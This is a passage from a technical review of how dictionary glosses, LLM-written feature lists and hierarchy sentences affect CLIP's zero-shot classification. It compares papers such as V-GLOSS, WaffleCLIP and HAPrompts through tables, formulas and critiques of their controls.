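*Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (Ogezi, Hauer and Kondrak, 2023) measured how the shared vector affects accuracy on ImageNet's two "crane" classes, the bird and the machine. With only the name, CLIP recognised 46% of the birds and none of the machines, as one would expect if every tie between the two classes went to the bird. With descriptions written for the right sense, accuracy was 78% for the bird and 76% for the machine.

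A language model given only a class name can also describe the wrong sense of it. When Menon and Vondrick prompted GPT-3 with the ImageNet class "Vespa", a brand of scooter, it listed the features of a wasp, because *vespa* is Italian for wasp. The name "Vespa scooter" or a gloss would have prevented this.

However, glosses help only if someone has linked the class to the right synset. ImageNet comes with these links, but most datasets don't. Ogezi and colleagues started from the most frequent sense of each class name, which was enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, they had to correct 18 of the 100 classes by hand. For instance, the most frequent sense of "ray" is a ray of light, but the images show the sea creature. Eight aircraft classes, out of 1,322 classes across their six datasets, had no suitable entry in WordNet or the larger BabelNet, so the researchers wrote those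 definitions themselves. Part of the benefit of an ontology therefore comes from people who looked at the dataset. A fair baseline would include the same information, for example by using "construction crane" instead of "crane".

Even a correct description can be ambiguous to the image-text model. When Menon and Vondrick searched for images that matched "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat", CLIP favoured stock photos of jaguars over images of jaguars that looked stocky.

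### What glosses leave out and feature lists get wrong

Glosses that leave out appearance often give a function or a category instead. The gloss for "corkscrew" is "bottle opener that pulls corks", which doesn't mention the spiral. The gloss for "brambling" is "Eurasian finch", and the gloss for "hen" is "adult female bird", which fits adult females of any bird species.

Ogezi and colleagues tested how well CLIP classifies ImageNet with one text per class. WordNet glosses gave 44.7% accuracy, against 71.0% for a single template with the class name. A gloss usually leaves out the word it defines, so the lower accuracy could reflect the missing name as well as any weakness in the definition. The result still shows that a gloss is a poor substitute for the name. The WordNet recipe includes both, which limits how much the gloss can reduce accuracy.

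Some WordNet terms may also be rare in CLIP's training captions, so a definition that relies on them may explain one rare name with another. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) gives the example of "anthozoan", WordNet's broader term for the sea anemone.

Feature lists use more familiar words, but some of the features aren't visible and others are shared between classes. When Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 for visual features of a jackfruit, it also listed taste and smell. CLIP's ten best matches for "Lion, which has tawny or golden fur" included two chow chows, even though the text names the lion. In *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics*, Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note that a language model working alone can produce concepts that don't tell the classes apart. Their system repeatedly revises the list, using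 a vision-language model as a critic.

Describing features that several concepts share could make the embeddings more consistent with the concept hierarchy, even if it lowers classification accuracy. For example, fur and four legs don't separate a cat from a dog, but mentioning them could bring both closer to "mammal".

Descriptions seem most useful when the model hasn't learned the name. Menon and Vondrick added a few images of Wordle, an online game that became popular after OpenAI trained CLIP, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. CLIP's top ten matches included none of the Wordle images when the search used the name, and all of them when it used generated features. The test is tiny, but it fits the idea that common words can stand in for a name missing from the training captions. For ordinary ImageNet classes, the same method raised accuracy from 73.0% to 76.2% on the largest CLIP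 model they used, though tests with random words cast doubt on how much of such gains comes from the descriptions' meaning ("Whether the content of a description matters").

### Visual glosses written with WordNet's help

Ogezi and colleagues tried to combine WordNet's precision with visual detail. Their method, V-GLOSS (for "visual glosses"), prompts a language model with a synset's synonyms, broader and narrower terms, usage examples and gloss, and has it describe what the concept looks like. Every prompt includes the same worked examples, which cover an eagle, a television, and both the animal and the baseball sense of "bat". The two "bat" examples show how to handle an ambiguous name. A 6.1-billion-parameter Cohere model wrote 50 descriptions for each class, and CLIP's text encoder turned them into vectors, which were then averaged.

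Many classification errors involved classes that look alike, such as alligators and crocodiles. V-GLOSS therefore has a contrastive step, in which the language model describes an alligator but not a crocodile. To find such pairs, the method measures how close two synsets are in WordNet using Wu-Palmer similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)},$$

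where c is the most specific concept above both a and b, and depth counts the levels from the top of the hierarchy. Suppose alligator and crocodile are at depth 10 and their shared parent, crocodilian, is at depth 9. Their similarity is then 18/20 = 0.9. If a truck, also at depth 10, shares only a concept at depth 3 with the alligator, the similarity is 6/20 = 0.3. For each class, V-GLOSS takes up to five others with a similarity of at least 0.5 and generates four contrastive descriptions for each, or up to 20 in addition to the 50 normal ones.

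WordNet was useful for finding classes that are easily confused visually. The classes most often confused with "African elephant" were "tusker" (44 images) and "Asian elephant" (6), and the method selected both. The contrastive descriptions mention a rounded snout for alligators and a V-shaped one for crocodiles, and they raised average accuracy on the two classes from 36% to 68%.

Ogezi and colleagues compared V-GLOSS with Radford and colleagues' set of 80 templates and with CuPL, an earlier method that asks a language model with 175 billion parameters what each class looks like. These are the accuracies in percent on a large CLIP model, where "Aircraft" and "Flowers" are datasets of 100 aircraft types and 102 kinds of flower:

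| Texts for each class | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 72.4 | 77.3 | 31.7 | 77.6 |
| 80 templates | 76.2 | 77.9 | 32.9 | 78.5 |
| CuPL | 76.7 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 79.7 |
| V-GLOSS, normal only | 77.3 | 77.5 | 33.2 | 79.2 |
| V-GLOSS, normal and contrastive | 78.5 | 78.2 | 38.7 | 81.3 |

Without the contrastive step, V-GLOSS beats CuPL only on ImageNet. The step adds 5.5 percentage points on aircraft and 2.1 on flowers, where all the classes are similar. The extra 20 texts alone probably don't explain this gain, because accuracy had levelled off at about 50 normal descriptions. The contribution of the WordNet information in the normal prompt is less clear, because CuPL also uses a different language model and different questions, and V-GLOSS came close to CuPL with a far smaller model. A direct test would run the same language model with and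 without the synset.

The generated glosses reached 72.3% in the test with one text per class, slightly more than the template, but they aren't always more visual than WordNet's. The one for "corkscrew" adds the spiral blade, but the one for "hen" is "Bird that lays eggs". For the goldfish, the language model dropped WordNet's "golden or orange-red" and added the fish's scientific family and native region. WordNet describes the goldfinch's face as crimson, and the generated gloss changes it to yellow.

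The contrastive step also changes what a concept vector represents. The vector for "alligator" depends on whether the dataset contains crocodiles, and its texts focus on what separates the two animals, whereas a hierarchy depends on what they share. The step might therefore improve accuracy while pushing siblings in the hierarchy apart. It also uses WordNet's tree to choose which classes to contrast, so comparing the vectors with WordNet would not be an independent test. Ogezi and colleagues tested classification and image generation but not how the vectors are arranged, so the effect on how well they match a hierarchy is unknown.

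### Dictionary text during training

All these recipes leave the encoder unchanged and hope that it can make sense of the new texts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *K-LITE*, put the dictionary into training instead. For an image with a class label, they looked up the label. For an image with a caption, they looked up its rarest noun phrase, such as "boxer" in "professional boxer is introduced to the crowd". They tried three kinds of text:

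- the path of broader terms in WordNet: boxer, combatant, person and so on up to "entity"
- the WordNet gloss: "someone who fights with his fists for sport"
- the definition in Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers: "a fighter in a boxing match"

They appended the result to the original text and encoded the two together. Unlike averaging, this lets the encoder use the name to interpret the definition and vice versa. If a word had several senses, they took the first.

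In the main comparison, Shen and colleagues trained models on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, after removing all images of the standard 1,000 classes. They then tested zero-shot accuracy on those classes and on a collection of 20 other datasets, adding the same kind of text at test time as in training:

| Text added in training and testing | ImageNet | 20 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 27.2% |
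| WordNet path | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| WordNet gloss | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Wiktionary definition | 30.2% | 33.4% |

All three helped, but the ordinary dictionary helped more than the ontology, probably because of shared vocabulary. Only 13% of the concepts in the 20 test datasets also occurred in the training data, and Wiktionary definitions raised this overlap to 51%. Accuracy improved on 16 of the datasets and fell on three. The failures included car and aircraft models, for which Wiktionary had no entry, and a set of satellite images in which two classes received the same definition.

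The model needed training on such text. When Shen and colleagues added dictionary text only at test time, the ordinary model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 28.2% to 4.9%, even though the text still included the class name. The model trained with Wiktionary definitions also did worse when tested without them, falling from 30.2% to 22.1%. CLIP should be less sensitive to such mismatches, since its web captions are far more varied than a list of class labels, and V-GLOSS shows that it can benefit from descriptions without retraining. But a gloss can still move a vector for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as an unfamiliar length or style.

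Dictionary text also helps less when a model has been trained on more data. Shen and colleagues took Florence, a Microsoft model trained on 800 million image-text pairs, and trained it further on ImageNet-21K. With Wiktionary definitions, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.74% to 85.80%. The same training without definitions reached 85.35%, so the definitions accounted for only 0.45 points of the 2.06-point gain.

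## Whether the content of a description matters

The text "hen, which has a beak" contains both a class name and a feature. If a list of such texts improves classification, the cause may be the features or the averaging over several sentences that all contain the name. The descriptions explain something about the model only if the features are responsible. Most attempts to separate the two effects have measured accuracy, but both effects could also change a hierarchy built from the vectors.

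### Feature lists as explanations

Menon and Vondrick offered their feature lists as explanations of CLIP's decisions. They called the model "explainable by construction" because a class's score splits into one part per feature. In one example, CLIP mistook an airliner for an albatross when given only the class names. With feature lists, it chose the airliner because the airliner's features matched the image better than the albatross's did.

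The split is exact, but each part is the similarity to a whole text, including the name. In an invented example, a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "hen, which has a beak" and 0.29 to "hen, which has" followed by random letters. The beak then accounts for only about 0.01 of the similarity, although 0.30 alone would suggest that the model had detected a beak.

Menon and Vondrick also tried editing the lists. GPT-3's features for "wedding" included a groom in a tuxedo, and the model missed many weddings from other cultures. Adding versions of the list with other clothing, such as a kimono, raised accuracy on these photographs. But the new rule classified an image as a wedding if any version of the list scored higher than the other classes. Because the test contained only wedding photographs, an extra version could not lower accuracy, whatever it described.

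### Random words in place of features

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the features with nonsense. Their method, WaffleCLIP, adds random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m") to the class name and averages over 30 such texts per class. They also rearranged GPT-3's features in several ways. These are the accuracies in percent for a base-size CLIP model:

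| Text added to "A photo of a {class}" | ImageNet | Average of 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3's features for the class | 63.1 | 58.6 |
| The same features with their words scrambled | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| One random set of features, shared by all classes | 62.9 | 58.2 |
| A different random set of features for each class | 61.4 | 56.8 |
| The whole feature list of another class | 59.6 | 55.0 |
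| Random words and characters | 63.3 | 58.6 |

Random text did as well as the features. On two other CLIP models, the features were ahead by only 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. The table also suggests a smaller gain than originally reported. Menon and Vondrick reported an improvement from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet for the same CLIP model, but their baseline was the class name alone. Putting "A photo of a" before the class name raises the baseline to 62.0%, so the features add only about one percentage point.

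Nonsense can help because the encoder's response to a name depends on the rest of the sentence. Suppose a photograph of a cat has these similarities, again invented:

| Text added to the name | Similarity to cat text | Similarity to dog text |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| foot loud | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| jmhj, !J#m | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| aks@, pg2f | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The first text alone gives the wrong answer, and the average gives the right one. More generally, write the vector for class c with added text d as $t_c + u_d + e_{c,d}$, where $t_c$ depends only on the class, $u_d$ only on the added text, and $e_{c,d}$ on the combination. For an image x and n added texts, the average similarity is

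$$x\cdot t_c \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} x\cdot u_d \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} x\cdot e_{c,d}.$$

If all classes share the same added texts, the middle term is the same for every class and can't change the ranking. If the errors are independent, the last term shrinks as n grows, which is the averaging effect.

If each class has its own random texts, the middle term varies between classes and adds error, which fits the lower accuracy in the fifth row. Using another class's complete list lowers accuracy more because its features all point towards the same wrong class. The formula also fits Roth and colleagues' finding that adding random noise directly to the text vectors did not help. Noise centred on a vector averages out to that vector, so any existing error remains.

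The content of the features therefore has some effect. The second and fifth rows use features from the same source and, on average, the same number per class, but assigning the features to the correct classes scores 1.7 points higher. GPT-3's features also changed more of CLIP's answers than random text did, for better and for worse. This suggests that the correct features carry information, but that its benefit roughly offsets the noise from giving each class different texts. The two kinds of text can also complement each other. Roth and colleagues combined random text with a broad concept such as "food", and adding GPT-3's features to this mixture raised the average from 59.5% to 60.2%, with the largest change on satellite images.

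On a dataset of car models, the features reduced accuracy from 58.5% to 57.1%. Roth and colleagues suspect that similar models received the same generic features, such as those common to all BMWs, which moved their vectors too close together. Shared features may still help a hierarchy, so content that lowers accuracy can still be useful.

### Using the class name only once

WaffleCLIP and Menon and Vondrick's method repeat the class name in every text, so both benefit from averaging. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2025) removes this benefit by using the name only once. The texts for apple pie, for example, are "An image of apple pie", "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". The method ranks classes by combining the image's similarity to the first text, multiplied by a weight w, with its average similarity to the others.

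Ma and colleagues also developed a way to select better descriptions. For each test image, CLIP first finds the three most likely classes from their names. The method then searches a pool of descriptions for those that fit one candidate better than the other two, judging by labelled images of all three. Between an albatross and a penguin, "sailing through the air" is useful and "is a seabird" is not. The selection keeps five descriptions per candidate in the comparison below. The paper's extended version (2024) adds a control that assigns the language model's descriptions to classes at random. These are the accuracies in percent, each at the most favourable value of w:

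| Texts | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite images | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 61.9 | 51.7 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 62.8 |
| Name and the class's own descriptions | 62.0 | 51.8 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 63.0 |
| Name and randomly assigned descriptions | 61.9 | 52.0 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 62.8 |
| Name and selected descriptions | 62.6 | 53.8 | 49.9 | 47.2 | 66.4 |

Without the repeated name, ordinary descriptions add almost nothing except on satellite images. A large w makes the other texts irrelevant, so the random row can hardly fall below the first row. The two rows can therefore be equal even if wrong descriptions do harm. The result still counts against ordinary descriptions, because they could have raised accuracy at any value of w and mostly didn't. ALIGN, a similar model from Google, had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy with its name-only prompt, the class's own descriptions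 and random descriptions.

Ma and colleagues then set w to 0, so that the class name no longer contributed to the final score. The descriptions came from Llama 3, which they had asked for features that separate easily confused classes:

| Texts without the name | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite images | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class's own descriptions | 11.65 | 3.47 | 28.11 | 17.77 | 3.19 |
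| Randomly assigned descriptions | 0.08 | 0.43 | 11.61 | 2.45 | 1.01 |
| Selected descriptions | 50.16 | 41.53 | 43.24 | 43.09 | 51.52 |

The last row is not comparable with the random row. The test of the selected descriptions only involved choosing among three candidates, which CLIP had found using the class names. The random descriptions score about as well as guessing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes (0.1%), so their test evidently didn't narrow the choices this way.

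CLIP's first choice by class name is correct for 61.9% of the images, so the three candidates include the correct class at least that often. Picking one of the three at random would therefore be right about 21% to 33% of the time. The selected descriptions do better than that, but by far less than the gap between 50.16% and 0.08% suggests. They are also less accurate than CLIP's first choice, so reordering the candidates by description alone lowers accuracy.

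Ma and colleagues tested whether restricting the candidates helps the language model's descriptions, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 61.99%. But the score in that test still included the class name, at its best weight, so restricting the choice to the top candidates by name alone could change little. A fair version of the second table would use all three kinds of description to rank the same three candidates.

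The method also needs labelled images to select descriptions, 732 for each ImageNet class, so it is closer to training a classifier than to zero-shot classification. A text can separate two classes in the embedding without describing either. For one image from the texture dataset, the method selected "fine mesh-like structure" and "Uniform pattern of parallel ridges" for the class "blotchy". Selecting from a pool that Ma and colleagues call random also raised accuracy on flowers from 62.8% to 66.1%, close to the 66.4% from the language model's pool. The language model's pool had a clearer advantage on textures, at 47.2% against 44.7%.

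Another way to prevent averaging is to score each class by its best-matching text alone. When Roth and colleagues did this with GPT-3's features, average accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below the 55.0% for the class name. But with Ma and colleagues' selected descriptions, the best match beat the average over ordinary descriptions on five of seven datasets. CLIP can therefore use some descriptions without averaging, at least when they have been chosen using labelled images. Scoring by the best match puts ordinary lists at a disadvantage, however, because a single feature such as "long tail" may fit many classes that the full list would separate.

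### Definitions and encyclopedia articles

The 11.65% accuracy for ordinary descriptions is low, but it is over a hundred times chance, so the features contain information about the class. The low accuracy also supports Schwalbe and colleagues' conclusion that visual features are not enough to identify a concept. WordNet's glosses, which usually also leave out the class name, reached 44.7% in Ogezi and colleagues' test. Their CLIP model was stronger, by about nine points when given class names, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

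One reason may be that a gloss often names a broader concept. The gloss for "brambling", "Eurasian finch", doesn't contain the bird's name, but it rules out everything except finches, whereas a feature such as "pointed ears" fits many animals. If so, the gloss would help more by placing the class in the ontology than by describing its appearance. Testing this would require removing the broader term from the gloss and measuring accuracy again.

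Longer texts can also help if a model learns to match them with images. Qu, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning*, compared class names with encyclopedia articles, using the same pretrained word vectors for both. Replacing names with articles raised accuracy on classes not seen in training from 52.1% to 61.6% for animals and from 20.4% to 29.0% for birds.

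Articles contain much that no photograph shows, such as diet and sound, and a single image shows only part of the rest. Qu and colleagues' own system therefore gives more weight to the parts of an article that match parts of the image. Replacing this matching with a plain average reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 80.0% on animals and from 52.8% to 39.4% on birds. Averaging can reduce the noise in a name's embedding, but it can also hide useful content. This is a concern for concept embeddings, which average all the texts for a concept before any image is involved.

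### Searching for the texts that suit a model

The experiments so far start with descriptions that people or language models supplied as useful. *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024) instead searched for the descriptions that lie closest to a class's images. It trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a reward. The model answered 25 questions about each class, and the reward for each answer was its average cosine similarity to images of the class. A penalty limited how much the model's behaviour changed during training.

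They repeated this for seven image-text models and six datasets of similar classes, such as dog breeds. In 33 of the 42 runs, the resulting descriptions gave higher accuracy than Radford and colleagues' 80 templates. They then used ChatGPT to classify each description by whether it contained information about the class and, if so, whether that information was visual. Its labels matched their own in 86% and 88% of the cases they checked.

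Many of the successful texts contained no information. An example is "Click to enlarge photo of", followed by the class name. In 10 of the 33 runs, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative, and in another 16 the uninformative ones raised accuracy considerably by themselves. In 19 runs the informative texts were enough to improve accuracy, and in 15 of these, non-visual information was the main factor or a significant one. The results for CLIP on flowers were especially clear:

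| Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 standard templates | 63.3% |
| All descriptions from the search | 73.7% |
| Uninformative descriptions only | 72.2% |
| Informative descriptions only | 73.8% |
| Informative and visual | 66.9% |
| Informative but non-visual | 73.5% |

These texts still contain the class name, so averaging contributes to their accuracy. But averaging can't explain the whole gain, because the baseline also averages over 80 texts. The wording must therefore matter in some way, even when it doesn't describe the flower.

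The reward partly explains why so many uninformative texts appeared. It measures only closeness to the class's own images, so a phrase that fits photographs in general can get a high reward without distinguishing that class from others. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence than the share of uninformative texts.

Non-visual information may also be useful. CLIP's texts for flowers often mentioned the plant family, and the one for the lenten rose included the scientific name *Helleborus*. Such a text gives the model another name for the class, as a WordNet synonym or broader term does. An ontology could therefore improve a vector even if none of its text describes appearance. Such an improvement would support using ontologies for classification, but not the claim that the model recognises the visible features in a description.

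The effect of a text also depends on the model. CLIP reached 73.7% accuracy on flowers with the texts found for it and 69.8% with those found for ALIGN, and ALIGN also did better with its own texts. Adding "Click to enlarge." to the standard template raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.2% to 78.2% but slightly lowered CLIP's. A one-point gain from a new kind of description could therefore come from a phrase that resembles the model's training captions.

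### Controls for a claim of interpretability

Comparing descriptions from different language models is not enough to test whether their content matters. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, tried several language models and four ways of asking for features, and CLIP's ImageNet accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 68.6%. This narrow range could mean that the descriptions were all equally good or that their content had little effect.

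Replacing the descriptions with random text of equal length would show how much of a gain comes from averaging and sentence form. WaffleCLIP only approximates this control. Its random texts take their length from the class names instead of the descriptions, and it uses 30 texts per class, while Menon and Vondrick's lists have at most about a dozen. A stricter control would keep the name, the number of texts and their length, and replace only the descriptive words. For the WordNet recipe, it would keep every synonym and replace the gloss with random words. If the resulting tree fits the ontology equally well, the meaning of the gloss did not contribute to the fit.

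Shuffling the descriptions between classes keeps all the texts but changes which class they belong to. Lower accuracy after shuffling shows that the model responds to the content, but not that the correct descriptions help, because wrong ones can mislead. The correct descriptions must also give higher accuracy than both the class name alone and the random text. A test of hierarchies would benefit from two kinds of shuffling. Swapping the descriptions of cat and dog would test whether the vectors reflect details of each animal, while swapping those of cat and truck would test only the broad distinction between animals and vehicles.

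The remaining control is to remove the name, including its synonyms and scientific forms, from every description. All methods must rank the same candidates, and the control should have access to any labelled images the other methods use for selection. Broader terms need a separate test because they are part of what an ontology is supposed to add. A description that still performs well without the name contains information the model can use. To support the claim that a particular feature explains a match, researchers would also have to change only that feature, for example from "pointed ears" to "round ears", and check that the similarity changes in the expected direction.

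## Descriptions that name broader and narrower concepts

A text can also state part of the hierarchy, as in "a beagle, which is a dog, which is an animal". Such a text may not describe anything visible, but it puts a rare name next to common ones and links related classes. The resulting vectors might fit an ontology better, but they might also move closer together because their texts share words, whether or not the model has learned that beagles are dogs.

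### Putting the parents before the class name

Keser and colleagues proposed such texts to test a model, not to improve it. They list a class's ancestors from the top of the tree down, followed by the class itself, so "cat" becomes "animal, pet, cat". Then they run ordinary zero-shot classification with the longer texts. They interpret higher accuracy as a sign that the ontology fits what the model has learned, and many errors in a class as a sign of a possible disagreement between the two.

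They tried this on CIFAR-10 with a ready-made tree of the ten classes, taking the names of its inner nodes once from WordNet and once from GPT-4:

| CLIP model | No parents | WordNet parents | GPT-4 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69% | 31% | 36% |
| ViT-B/32 | 89% | 40% | 53% |
| ViT-L/14 | 95% | 52% | 54% |

The models misclassified most of the classes with technical parent names, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". Keser and colleagues concluded that the models' knowledge either conflicts with these parts of the ontologies or lacks them. But both versions use the same tree, so a test of the hierarchy alone should give the same result for both. For ViT-B/32 the results differ by 13 points, so the wording of the parent names matters a great deal. The unfamiliar format may matter too, since Shen and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they gave a model dictionary text that it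 had not been trained on.

The paper also reports a control that uses parents from the tree the model produced, and accuracy hardly changed (67%, 85% and 92%). These figures are identical to those from another experiment in the paper, which passes images down that tree branch by branch, so they may not come from chain prompts. A more useful control would give each class false parents with equally common names. If "vehicle, car, cat" lowers accuracy no more than "animal, pet, cat" does, the drop is not evidence about the ontology.

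Chain prompts would cause a different problem when vectors are compared with an ontology. If the names "cat" and "truck" have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an extra word adds (0, 0, 1) to both, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.5, whether the word is true of both, one or neither. A tree built from such vectors would tend to reproduce whatever ontology supplied the words, so its agreement with that ontology would reveal little about the model.

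### Fixed templates with the parent's name

A milder version keeps the standard prompt and averages it with three others that insert the parent's name in different positions. In *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, Erdelez, Mettes and Bozorgtabar (2026) used it as a baseline for HyCoCLIP, a CLIP-like model that places its vectors in hyperbolic space. Room in this curved space grows quickly with distance from the centre, so broad concepts can lie near the centre and narrow ones further out. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 45.1% to 44.9%, although one might expect this model to benefit from parent names if any model does.

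Erdelez and colleagues also measured tree-induced error, the number of links in the hierarchy between the predicted class and the true one. They averaged it over 11 datasets and split each dataset's classes in half, because their own method learns its prompts on one half. The fixed templates are not learned, so for them the halves are just two sets of classes. Their error rose from 2.155 to 2.234 on one half and fell from 2.110 to 2.017 on the other, which doesn't suggest a dependable effect.

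Results vary more across individual datasets. On the half that got worse overall, nine datasets together improved slightly, but worse results on satellite images and human actions outweighed this gain. One of the largest improvements was on textures, from 2.96 to 2.52 on the other half. The parent concepts for textures, such as "spotted pattern" for "polka-dotted", are themselves short visual descriptions.

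Mistakes in the hierarchy also produce wrong parents. When a dataset had no suitable hierarchy, Erdelez and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 group the classes, then checked the result against structural rules, such as avoiding parents with a single child. The finished trees list walking a dog under "equestrian sport" and the king protea, which is not an orchid, under "orchid". A template that names the parent passes such mistakes on to the model, and because the error measure uses the same tree, the model scores better when it agrees with them.

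Identifying the correct parent class doesn't help a model distinguish between classes that share that parent. In the method that Erdelez and colleagues developed, the model scores parent classes separately and adds a quarter of each parent's score to the score of every class below it. This corrected the label of a satellite image of residential buildings that the model had mistaken for pasture, because the two classes have different parents. The method couldn't help when the model mistook an MD-87 airliner for an MD-90, because both are narrow-body airliners and receive the same bonus.

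### Asking a language model about a class's relatives

*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) describes hierarchy-aware prompts (HAPrompts), which give the hierarchy to a language model instead of to CLIP. Liang and Davis ask ChatGPT two kinds of question. The first compares the class with its siblings and with the siblings of its ancestors: "How does {query class} look differently from {related class}?" For example, a cleaver is compared in detail with a letter opener, its sibling, but only once with power tools as a group. The second asks what the class looks like and adds an ancestor in brackets, as in "cleaver (a type of knife)". The ancestor also clarifies the class name. Without it, ChatGPT sometimes interpreted ImageNet's "hay" as the greeting "hey".

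The aim was to make errors less severe as well as less frequent. Liang and Davis define the distance between two classes as the height of their lowest common ancestor in the tree. Severity is the average distance over the wrong answers only. The average over all answers, with 0 for correct ones, is then

$$\text{mean distance} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{severity}.$$

They compared HAPrompts with CLIP's standard templates and with CuPL, which asks for descriptions without using a hierarchy:

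| Texts | Accuracy, ImageNet | Severity, ImageNet | Mean distance, ImageNet | Accuracy, 5 datasets | Severity, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP templates | 76.58% | 5.46 | 1.28 | 76.19% | 2.48 |
| CuPL | 76.53% | 5.42 | 1.27 | 77.51% | 2.45 |
| HAPrompts | 77.12% | 5.38 | 1.23 | 78.49% | 2.43 |

The errors became only about 1.5% less severe on ImageNet. If severity had stayed at 5.46, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced the mean distance to 1.25, so more than half of the improvement in mean distance comes from making fewer errors. Across the five datasets combined, CuPL achieves over half of the reduction in severity without any hierarchy.

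Average severity can also fall when a model gets worse. If a model that makes ten errors at distance 5 starts making ten more at distance 1, its average severity drops from 5 to 3. Liang and Davis observed this on ImageNet when they used only the comparisons with siblings. Severity improved, but accuracy was much lower because the model made many additional mild errors.

With descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ImageNet accuracy was 76.45%, slightly below the accuracy with CLIP's templates, while severity was 5.36, slightly better than with ChatGPT. The small effect on severity therefore looks more robust to the choice of language model than the gain in accuracy. It is unclear whether the effect on severity comes from the hierarchy, because no experiment compared each class with randomly chosen classes instead of its relatives.

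### Hierarchy sentences against visual descriptions

*Injection Without Distortion* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared hierarchy sentences with visual descriptions in object detection, where a model draws a box around an object and names it. The detectors choose the name by similarity to CLIP's text vectors, much as in zero-shot classification. The hierarchy sentences come from SHiNe, a 2024 method in which a language model lists broader and narrower concepts for a class. SHiNe turns these into sentences of the form "a {child}, which is a {query}, which is a {parent}" and averages the sentences' vectors to represent the class. For the visual descriptions, a language model describes the class's appearance in detail.

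The main dataset, iNatLoc, labels organisms at six levels. A bat star, for instance, belongs to the phylum Echinodermata at the broadest level and the species *Patiria miniata* at the narrowest. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a box as correct if it has the right name and overlaps the true box sufficiently. These are the results for the detector with the most training data. The last two columns add GeCoin, Wu and colleagues' own method:

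| Level | Class name | Hierarchy sentences | Visual description | Hierarchy with GeCoin | Visual with GeCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 60.2 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Genus | 57.5 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Family | 74.9 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Order | 67.2 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| Class | 67.2 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| Phylum | 64.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

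Both kinds of text greatly improve results for species and slightly worsen them for phyla. Without GeCoin, visual descriptions work better for species, genera and families, while hierarchy sentences work better for the three broader levels. This is plausible, since members of a species look alike, whereas the phylum Chordata includes fish, frogs and people, and no single visual description fits them all. But the two differ by at most 2.8 points, and they also use different amounts of text. By default, the hierarchy sentences use ten broader and narrower concepts, while the visual description is a single text.

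Hierarchy sentences don't always lower scores at the broadest level. With two weaker detectors, they raised the phylum score from 31.6 to 33.5 and from 32.5 to 36.9. On FSOD, a second dataset with three levels, they improved the broadest-level score for all four main detectors.

### What GeCoin's projection preserves

Wu and colleagues explain the harm geometrically. In their account, the added text pulls a broad concept towards its subconcepts and destroys the right angles between broad concepts and the differences among narrower ones (the section "Where the hierarchy in the embeddings comes from" covers the evidence for these angles). GeCoin therefore removes the part of the added text that points in the concept's own direction. If q is the vector for the class name and K the average vector of the added texts, then

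$$K_\perp = \left(I - \frac{q\,q^{\top}}{\|q\|^2}\right)K, \qquad q_{\text{new}} = q + K_\perp.$$

This version applies to concepts without known subconcepts. When a concept has known subconcepts, GeCoin also removes the parts of K that lie along their vectors.

With hierarchy sentences, GeCoin outperforms SHiNe at every level and turns the loss for phyla into a gain over the class name alone. Wu and colleagues report a 5.4-point gain for phyla, but this is the gain over SHiNe. The gain over the class name alone is 3.1 points with hierarchy sentences and 0.6 with visual descriptions.

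The explanation is less convincing. What the simple formula guarantees is that the inner product of the new vector with q equals that of q with itself. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the concept's core meaning survives. But similarity in CLIP depends on direction, and the projection changes the direction more than plain addition does. Take q = (1, 0) and K = (0.8, 0.6):

| Method | New vector | Inner product with q | Cosine with q |
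|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| Projection | (1, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.86 |

This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. If q and K have length 1 and cosine c, the new vector has the following cosine with q:

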